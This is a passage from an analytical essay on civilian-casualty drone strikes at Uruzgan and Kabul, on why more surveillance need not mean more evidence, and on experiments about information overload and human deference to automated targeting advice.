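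He found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but concluded that the strike went against the intent of a 2009 directive aimed at reducing civilian harm. General Stanley McChrystal, the US and NATO commander in Afghanistan, had issued that directive. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and gave two junior officers a milder admonishment.

McChrystal also ordered units to practise difficult scenarios before deployment and learn standard terms for describing what they saw, and he ordered a travelling team to evaluate and train command posts in Afghanistan. He asked the Air Force to write guidance on the use of drones and to investigate the crew. He accepted McHale's recommendation to stop using "military-age male", because people had come to hear it as a description of an enemy. These measures address how information was lost at Uruzgan, but they rely on people choosing their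 words carefully under pressure.

*US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) pointed out that the Air Force's drone had fired no weapons. But the helicopters attacked because of a commander's beliefs about the convoy, and much of the information behind those beliefs came from the drone crew.

### The white car in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans during the evacuation from Afghanistan. Commanders expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said in a Department of Defense briefing that they had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the US drone strike, some of which supported each other and some of which conflicted. One recurring warning was that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white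 Toyota Corolla.

On the morning of 29 August, as many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones were watching a compound that commanders considered their best lead. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, and the drone crews followed it for the rest of the day.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented the organisation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Admits ‘Over the Horizon’ Afghanistan Strike Killed Civilians* reports that drone operators and analysts watched people load what they took to be explosives into the car. The containers held water. A heavy container looks much the same from above whatever is in it, so the analysts' conclusion depended on what they already believed about the driver.

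That afternoon Ahmadi drove into the compound where his family lived. A man walked up to the car, and the watchers took him for an accomplice. The Department of Defense reported that commanders chose this moment partly because the car had stopped and they thought a strike there would endanger fewer civilians. They also set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed Ahmadi and nine others. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as three men and seven children, the youngest two years old.

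The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, said, according to CBS News. Said could find the child much more easily because he knew where to look and could replay the recording. He acknowledged to reporters that he had "the luxury of time" to review the data over weeks, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

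### Said's inquiry and the dispute over accountability

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of his classified report, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It says that those involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they had interpreted the intelligence and eight hours of movements. Said found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

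He recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of the overall picture during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. The first recommendation suits the problem, but the summary describes neither the procedures nor which evidence people misread because of their expectations. Outsiders therefore largely have to rely on Said's judgment about bias at Kabul, whereas they can trace it remark by remark at Uruzgan.

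In December 2021, the US military decided to hold nobody accountable. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the facts reported by the New York Times and the Washington Post were compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken all feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. Even if the team sincerely believed the car was carrying a bomb, it could still have failed to check properly who was standing beside it. Said had the classified evidence and found no violation, but he was an Air Force general judging a US military operation. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* criticised the decision to keep his report secret because nobody outside the government could test its conclusions.

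In January 2023, the New York Times obtained, through a lawsuit, 66 pages of a separate investigation that Central Command had never finished (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, 2023). Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that, according to these documents, the command knew of possible civilian deaths within hours of the strike. The Department of Defense had attributed its first, inaccurate public statements to hurried reviews that it believed at the time. On 17 September 2021, almost three weeks after the strike, it publicly admitted killing ten civilians.

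Said told reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from a "very unique" one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his own account raises doubts about the basic targeting methods. At least one similar mistake is on record, though a single case doesn't show how common such mistakes are. The New York Times, which obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq. American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into what they took to be an enemy position. A military review later found that the object was a child.

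### Why more video need not mean more evidence

Bayes' rule helps explain how eight hours of observation can add so little. Suppose one in every 100 cars matching a description is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 99. An observer then sees something that is three times as likely if the car is hostile as if it is harmless. The rule multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%.

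Now suppose that there are five such observations and each is independent, meaning that once we know whether the car is hostile, one observation tells us nothing more about the next. The odds are multiplied by three five times:

1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/99

This is a probability of 243/342, or about 71%. But if the last four observations only repeat the interpretation of the first, the observer has one piece of evidence, and the probability is still about 3%. The log would show five suspicious entries in both cases. Even at 71%, a force that attacked every such car would hit a harmless one nearly three times in ten.

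The invented numbers simplify real surveillance, which usually lies somewhere between these extremes. In Kabul, the containers and the man who approached the car might have been separate pieces of evidence if analysts had judged each without knowing about the warning. Once they suspected the driver, they were more likely to see a container as explosives and a man in a courtyard as an accomplice. Video from six drones doesn't provide six independent opinions if everyone interpreting it starts from the same tip. The Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 had a similar problem.

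Longer surveillance also gives an innocent person more chances to look guilty. If a harmless driver has a 20% chance of doing something suspicious each hour, and the hours are independent, his chance of doing so at least once in eight hours is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Observers can correct for this by giving proper weight to the uneventful hours, but they seldom include those hours in their radio reports.

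The Uruzgan crew also made a mistake when they saw no rifles and assumed the rifles were hidden. If seeing a rifle makes a group more likely to be hostile, then a careful search that finds none must make it less likely. Observers who count both results as suspicious learn nothing from the search. For example, if observers would see a rifle in 60% of armed groups and 20% of civilian ones, seeing one triples the odds that the group is hostile (60/20), and seeing none halves them (40/80).

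In fairness to the crew, repeated failures to see a rifle aren't independent either. The sensor operator said that on infrared he could make out a rifle only if somebody moved or fired it, so an hour of dark video without one was weak evidence of innocence. A report of a child was probably stronger evidence. If such a report is five times as likely when a convoy is harmless, it would cut the odds that the convoy in the earlier example is hostile from 243:99 to about 49:99, and the probability from 71% to 33%. One message can therefore undo much of what hours of suspicious observations seem to establish, if it reaches the person making the decision.

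### Time to wait, check and call off a strike

Defenders of long surveillance can reply that it lets commanders wait for a better moment or decide not to attack. Geographical Imaginations (2023) quotes a report that, before a drone strike in Jalalabad shortly before the one in Kabul, the Americans watching the video held fire until their target's wife and children had left a compound. A pilot passing over at high speed could not have waited like that. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the video probably saved their lives.

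Uruzgan also provides partial support. At about 05:14 the gunship's crew said they were ready to fire, and the controller told them that the ground commander intended to destroy the vehicles. The commander held back because of the distance and the lack of identified weapons, and the Predator let him keep track of the convoy while he waited. The delay gave the analysts time to notice the change of direction and the lawyer time to object. The Americans had the information they needed to call off the strike, but it was in Florida and Kandahar.

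McKenzie said his forces in Kabul had not had "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", meaning a picture of someone's normal routine built up over a long period. Several days of video might well have shown that Ahmadi went to the same office every morning. But during those eight hours, an analyst could also have asked which organisation used the building where he had stopped. The answer would have been more useful than another hour of video because it would not have depended on how anyone interpreted the footage.

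It is hard to say how often surveillance leads commanders to cancel a strike, because a cancelled strike kills no one and seldom produces a public record. Holder notes that Uruzgan is the only drone operation with such detailed public records, and he urges governments to release records of uneventful operations as well. Casualty rates for whole campaigns could also help, although they have their own problems.

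There is some reason to think that drones made the outcome of both attacks worse. After the gunship left Uruzgan at 05:34, only the Predator could see the convoy. Without it, the ground commander would probably have lost track of the vehicles, and the passengers might have driven on to Kandahar. But the gunship's crew might have attacked before leaving if no drone had been available to take over. In Kabul, US forces without drones could hardly have followed Ahmadi across the city or attacked him at home. They would have had to rely on guards to stop a suspicious car at the airport. That would have spared his family but left the guards and crowds more exposed if a real bomber had come.

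## Experiments on giving commanders more information

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether more information improves decisions by giving people different amounts of it about the same kind of problem and checking their answers. Nobody can rerun the Uruzgan or Kabul strike with less video to make the same comparison. In several laboratory experiments, extra information improved accuracy little or not at all, and in a few, people did worse with it. It also changed how sure people felt, which matters because people often act once they feel sure enough.

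### Confidence and accuracy in a case file

In 1965 the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment on how people judge a stranger from a case file. The 32 participants were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and six undergraduates. They read the life story of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 questions, which called for a general impression of his personality, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

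| What the judges had read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of Kidd as an adult | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| The above and his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| The above and his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| The above and his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

At the start, the judges were about 7 percentage points too confident. By the end they were 25 points too confident, because their confidence had risen by almost 20 points and their accuracy by less than 2. The psychologists' confidence ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

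If people act once they feel at least 50% sure, then on these averages Oskamp's judges would have held back after the first three parts and acted after the fourth, when they were still wrong nearly three times in four. Extra information can therefore lead to more mistaken actions without making anyone's judgement less accurate. An extra hour of drone video could likewise make a crew that already suspects a driver more likely to strike by mistake.

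Oskamp used only one case file, and his judges did little better than guessing, so the file may have held little that helped with those questions. A more useful file might have raised their accuracy. But an unhelpful file would not explain why the judges grew so much more confident when their accuracy hardly improved. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015) note in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* that scholars of clinical judgement almost universally advise clinicians to be less confident. This advice is sensible but does not tell clinicians which judgements to doubt.

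### Finding targets with one, five or nine reports

A computer game in which players hunt "high-value targets" on a map is a closer match to military work. In *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making* (Marusich and colleagues, 2016), 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory played it alone. A new target appeared every 15 seconds on a 14-by-14 grid and stayed still. Players could not see the target, so they read text reports of its position and sent one of four units to capture it.

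Each player completed one round with a single report per target, one with five and one with nine. Half the reports gave the right square, and the rest were off by one square up, down, left or right. All the reports on a target arrived within 16 seconds and stayed on the screen.

The extra reports were worth having. After one report, the chance that the named square is right is 50%, and each of its four neighbours has a 12.5% chance. If a second report names the same square, the probability becomes

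0.5² / (0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 0.25 / 0.3125 = 80%.

A third matching report raises it to 94%. Reports that disagree can be even more useful. If one report puts the target at C7 and another puts it at C9, the target must be at C8, the only square within one step of both.

The players did not capture targets faster when they had more reports. On average they took 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine. Chance could easily have produced these differences, so they do not show that the extra reports slowed the players down. With only 24 players, a small improvement or slowdown could also have gone unnoticed.

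Marusich and colleagues then ran a program that received the same reports at the same times as the players and combined them perfectly. It sent a unit after the first report and redirected it if later ones pointed elsewhere. The program was much faster with five reports than with one, and slightly faster still with nine. The information was therefore good enough to help, and a computer, at least, had time to use it. Capture times alone cannot show whether the players tried to combine the reports and failed, or gave up and followed the first one.

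### Sharing everything with a partner

In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues had 28 pairs of students play a version with two roles. An intelligence officer read the reports and marked likely positions on the map, and an operations officer moved the units. In some pairs, each player saw only the information for their own role. In the other pairs, both players saw everything, as members of a network-centric force are supposed to.

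Pairs who shared everything were not significantly faster or slower, but they rated their understanding of the situation lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76). The researchers suggest that players who could see their partner's raw reports began to second-guess the partner's work. Pairs tended to be slower when the operations officer sometimes moved well before the partner had marked a position and sometimes well after. This is a correlation, and struggling pairs may have acted more erratically.

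Oskamp's judges grew more confident as they received more information, while these players grew less confident, possibly because a case file reads as one continuous story and the raw reports openly contradicted each other. Lower trust can also be useful. On the Vincennes, a little doubt would have led the officer beside the captain to check his own console before passing on the false report of a dive.

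The experiment also tested what happens when people are wrong about which source to believe. Two sources supplied the reports, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when labels on the screen gave these figures correctly, 13.2 with no labels, and 17.0 when the labels were swapped. The swapped labels clearly slowed pairs down, but the gain from correct labels was small enough to be chance. Wrong information about a source's reliability may therefore hurt a commander more than correct information helps.

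### Why the extra information did not help

Marusich and colleagues never ran the target hunt without time pressure, so they could not tell whether people had too little time, which is the obvious explanation, or would have struggled to combine the reports at any speed. In a 1991 experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, Moray and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations. They told people the best rule for deciding which task to do next, but under enough time pressure people could not apply it fast enough and fell back on much poorer rules of thumb. Time pressure explains Oskamp's result less well, since his judges only had to read a file and answer questions.

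New information can also distract people from something more important. Even a chat window scrolling at the edge of a screen takes attention, according to Cummings and colleagues, because the reader must keep deciding whether the latest line matters. At Uruzgan, the Predator crew had to handle chat messages, radio calls and video at the same time. Players who receive nine reports in 16 seconds likewise get more interruptions as well as more information. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to show some players all nine reports at once.

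The players in the target hunt did not have to search for anything, so the effort of searching cannot explain why more information did not help them. It may explain the result of a 2009 experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, which Marusich and colleagues summarise. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Some received a fixed piece of extra information, such as the probability of freezing. Others could ask for any or all of the available pieces, and they made worse decisions. Most of them asked for several kinds, although many learned to ask for fewer. They had to choose, read and combine the information, and the experiment does not show which of these steps made their decisions worse.

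Another possibility is that people feel obliged to use information because somebody has provided it. The Australian psychologist Mary Omodei and her colleagues concluded from simulated firefighting that more information is not always better. Marusich and colleagues report a simpler example, an experiment in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games less accurately when they also knew the teams' names. Reading a name takes a second, so time pressure and searching are unlikely causes. People presumably gave the names too much weight.

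These effects vary from person to person. In a 1990 experiment described in the same paper, Chewning and Harrell asked people to use four, six or eight indicators to predict whether firms were heading for financial trouble. About a third showed signs of information overload, ignoring some of the indicators and making less consistent judgements. An average for the whole group would not show that most people coped.

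### When more information or a better display helps

The Link 16 trials are the strongest evidence that more information helps. The data link gave F-15 pilots more information and also spared them the work of building a picture from spoken reports. Players in the target hunt, by contrast, received more text and had to build the picture themselves. They might well have gained from nine reports if the computer had shown them the most likely square, as the researchers' program could have done.

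People can filter information too. In a controlled experiment with professional emergency responders, teams understood the situation less well when they received raw messages without a summary or a coordinator to decide who needed what. The Predator crew's intelligence coordinator had a similar job at Uruzgan, and that case shows that people can also filter out the wrong information.

Software filters carry a similar risk. Cummings and colleagues describe early tests of two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed all the details, and military users found it too much work. The other used graphics and a search program that narrowed the options, and users felt it left out details they needed to understand the problem. The Navy tried to avoid both problems in its TADMUS displays by grouping the evidence around the judgement an officer had to make.

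Users' preferences are a poor guide to which display works. In command-and-control studies that Cummings and colleagues cite, operators preferred realistic 3-D icons but performed better with ordinary flat symbols. A table that logged what had changed during an interruption seemed to help people catch up better than a replay of the raw video did.

Drews, Siebeneck and Cova (2015) gave fire commanders simulated wildfires and asked, with no time limit, what nearby residents should do to protect themselves. Commanders with more expertise looked up less information and made decisions that were just as good, perhaps because they knew what they could safely ignore.

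Designers cannot easily give beginners this skill by showing them less information, and doing so helps only if the relevant information is kept. In *Reduced processing decision support for competent firefighters*, inexperienced commanders decided faster when a display limited how much they had to process, but they were still much less accurate than experienced commanders, who appeared to pick out more relevant features.

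Extra information about causes can also make decisions worse. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes experiments in which researchers told people what causes what before asking them to choose. This helped in made-up situations, such as a question about mind-reading aliens, but it made people's choices less accurate on subjects they knew from their own lives, possibly because they began to doubt what they already knew. It is unclear how this applies to an officer, whose knowledge comes from training and years of practice.

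A short experiment may miss benefits that take time to appear. In one set of trials, a shared display slowed teams down at first. They later performed better, even after the display was gone, because they had learned what their teammates needed. The target hunt may have been too short to show a similar benefit, since the students played only three rounds of 18 targets each.

### From games to decisions to kill

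Marusich and colleagues argue that their game favoured the players because every report was relevant, the goal was clear and nobody had to remember anything. They reason that people who could not use extra information in the game would be unlikely to do better when tired and under fire. This argument is fair for untrained individuals but weaker for a command post, where trained staff divide the work and may filter reports before the commander sees them.

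The larger problem is that every target in the game was a real enemy, so players had to work out where targets were but never whether they were enemies. A wrong guess delayed players by a few seconds, and the game did not reward holding back. The crews at Kunduz and Uruzgan misjudged who they were attacking. An experiment on that kind of error would need to include harmless people as well as enemies, and to count attacks on harmless people separately from failures to attack enemies.

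Firefighting games also leave out part of the decision to kill, because the commander never has to judge whether a target is a civilian. They do reproduce time pressure, uncertainty and danger to life. In *Networked Fire Chief*, Omodei, Elliott and colleagues (2005) distinguish physical fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation looks like the real thing, from psychological fidelity, meaning whether it makes people think as they would on the job. A plain map on a screen can therefore be a good test of how commanders divide their attention, but it is much poorer at testing how they weigh the risk of killing a child against the risk of losing their own soldiers.

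Oskamp's experiment involved no weapons or danger, but in one way its task was more like the Kabul strike than either game was. His judges read a growing but incomplete record of a man's life and had to decide what sort of man he was, and nobody told them after each part how many answers they had got wrong. The analysts who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car for eight hours were in much the same position.

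## Experiments on automated advice about targets

Players in the target hunt had to work out the answer from raw reports, but a decision-support system gives people an answer, such as which missile to use or whether an aircraft is hostile. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often followed wrong answers from such systems, even when they could have checked them. But in several of these experiments the system was wrong half the time, so those results alone cannot show whether a more accurate system would help.

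### A simulated cockpit and a missile display

The best-known early experiment comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer's help, and concluded that those without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller results, which are more favorable to the computer.

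Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

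Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Across all 100 events, however, the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 and the others to 83.68. The aided students got about 11 more correct on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At the same gain and loss per event, the aid would have lowered the total score only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. A total score is a poor measure for weapons, though, because one wrong instruction to fire can matter more than dozens of correct instructions about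 fuel.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not following it out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who thought it had failed more often tended to make fewer errors, possibly because people who kept checking the gauges also noticed more of its failures.

A few years later, the US Navy was designing controls for a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed grid of missiles and targets and asked which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student solved one problem with the bare grid and another with icons that ranked the three best missiles. For half of them, the second problem included intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which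 made its recommendation wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. They chose the right missile less often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. This could be automation bias, but the students who got a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their problem harder. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare these students with others who had the same intelligence but no recommendation.

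Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested automated advice with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. For the next Tomahawk prototype, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer work out which missiles could reach the target but left the choice among them to the operator. This would save operators a tedious search without suggesting an answer that depended on information the computer did not have.

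### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a tick for enemies and four a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

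After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, when it could not process them. It agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
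|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices about firing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The participants took the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. Participants were less willing to change their identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the robot's advice was less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

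The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some students sat with a life-size humanoid and others saw it projected on a screen, and both groups deferred to it equally. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a machine that gave its opinions in a text box. People could therefore defer about as much to military software that has no face or voice.

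When the robot happened to agree with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. Oskamp's judges had also become more confident without good reason.

These results show that people defer to a machine they know little about, even after it has told them it can be wrong. The experiments had no human adviser, so they do not show whether people defer more to machines than to other people. They also do not show that accurate advice does harm. Someone who is right 72% of the time will do worse by following random advice, but might do better by following a good adviser just as often.

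The participants also had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. It disagreed with them in six of the 12 trials, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would still have disagreed with a typical student in about four. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble the way armed forces identify targets, and they want it repeated with soldiers and police.

### How accurate an adviser must be

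A little algebra shows when this much deference helps. Suppose there are two possible answers, such as enemy or civilian. The person is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The aid is right and the person wrong in *p*(1 − *a*) of cases, and switching then corrects a mistake. The person is right and the aid wrong in *a*(1 − *p*) of cases, and switching then creates one. If the person switches in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, accuracy changes by

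*s* × [*p*(1 − *a*) − *a*(1 − *p*)] = *s*(*p* − *a*)

Switching therefore raises accuracy if the aid is more accurate than the person and lowers it if the aid is less accurate. In Holbrook's first experiment, *a* was 0.721 and *s* was 0.583. If the aid's advice is random, *p* is 0.5, and accuracy should fall to 0.721 + 0.583 × (0.5 − 0.721), or about 59%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the same *s* would raise accuracy to about 83%.

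The formula can be checked against the experiments. People almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so about 72% of those answers should have been right in the first experiment, compared with 53.8% when it disagreed. Averaging the two gives an overall accuracy of 63%, while the formula gives 59%. For the second experiment, the same method gives 53% and the formula gives 55%. The robot lowered accuracy over all trials by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, roughly half the losses in the trials where it disagreed.

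The formula is only approximate because participants didn't switch answers at random. They were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, perhaps because they had been less sure of it. The formula also treats killing a civilian and sparing an enemy as equally bad, which is inconsistent with the law and which most commanders would reject.

The same behaviour can be automation bias with one machine and algorithm aversion with another. People who switch to the aid's answer in 58% of disagreements rely on it far too much if the aid is guessing. If the aid is right 90% of the time, they rely on it too little, because they score 83%, which is better than they could do alone but worse than the aid's 90%. An experiment that reports only how often people switched therefore doesn't show which mistake they made.

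People and machines together could in principle be right more than 90% of the time. If people switched to the aid's answer only when it was right, the two would fail only when both were wrong, and with independent errors they would be right 97% of the time. If the same things fool both, as may have happened with the Patriot batteries' radars, they would still fail only when both were wrong, but that would happen more often, so having a person check the machine would help less.

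### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared advice from machines with advice from people. They asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

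Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. People changed 23% of their answers after receiving it. Random advice differs from people's answers about half the time, so they must have switched in a little under half of disagreements, somewhat less often than Holbrook's participants did.

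People switched their answers most often on the advice of a well-trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. They also switched more in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice round wrong followed an AI more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores, which makes sense because people who had done badly had more reason to want help.

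Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI, so they combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index. After advice from an AI, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. The researchers concluded that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts judge it best.

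The switching rates alone cannot support that conclusion, because 16% might be too low for a good aid. Some further evidence for it is that, among people who did badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up a wrong answer when an AI offered the correct one. But very few participants were close to expert, and only 25 got full marks on the two knowledge questions.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

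| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Wrong AI advice followed in easier rounds, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

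Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the ratio is similar. By either count, the cadets were much less likely to change their minds. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the civilians hardly did.

Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias may come mostly from how they counted. They counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about 258 of them. If the cadets were right at first in 77% of those, as they were in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI about 199 times. They would then have rejected a correction in only about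 30 of the 229 rounds counted as aversion.

The difference in automation bias is more convincing because it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But military training may not have caused it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half the cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

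The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The civilians had little reason to resist random advice, since someone who is guessing loses almost nothing by following it. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of such a large difference. Knowledge of AI also did not predict these errors once the researchers had separated cadets from civilians, although one might expect people who knew more to make fewer of them if West Point's teaching about AI were responsible.

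The cadets' attention to testing is a good sign for calibrated reliance. They responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, but that information was misleading. The advice was random in both cases, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officers who adjust their trust to a system's test record can likewise go wrong if the tests did not resemble the conditions they are fighting in.

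### Why a better aid can lead to more missed errors

People have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. An operator who checks every case soon finds a mistake and keeps looking if the machine errs once in ten cases, but if it errs once in a thousand, he may spend days checking and find nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

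Reliable automation can make drivers less attentive. In an earlier study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he "got so comfortable" that he missed his exits while dealing with emails and calls.

A more accurate aid can lead to more uncorrected mistakes if people stop checking quickly enough. The table uses invented figures for three aids that each handle 1,000 cases.

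| Aid's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share the operator catches | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% doubles the number of uncaught errors here, because the operator's checking declines faster than the aid improves. With the most accurate aid, the operator misses nine errors out of ten, but fewer errors go uncaught than with any other aid. A force that judged operators only by the share of errors they caught would wrongly conclude that this aid was the most dangerous.

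The figures also show that a human check may prevent few mistakes. The operator of the most accurate aid prevents one mistake in 1,000 cases. An army that relies on people to approve recommendations from a system such as Maven therefore needs to know how often those people catch its errors, as well as how accurate the system is.

### Training, explanations and forced checks

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that they must. A third group also had a lesson about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

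Only the lesson about automation bias clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must check. The lesson did not change how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce. This is understandable, because people can check an instruction they receive, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event.

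Neither the prompt to verify nor a second person had any effect. The result for pairs is discouraging for weapons crews, including the two soldiers in a Patriot control station. A second person may relax because somebody else is watching, although Skitka's second person also had to do multiplication problems and so could not watch full time.

A person who knows why a computer has labelled a vehicle hostile can look for a flaw in the reasoning, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An analyst could quickly check an explanation such as "the aircraft is descending" if the altitude were on the same screen, but would have to review hours of video to check "the driver's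 movements match those of known militants."

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Designers may hide the computer's answer until users have given their own, or ask users why the computer might be wrong. In experiments where people made one decision at a time, such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

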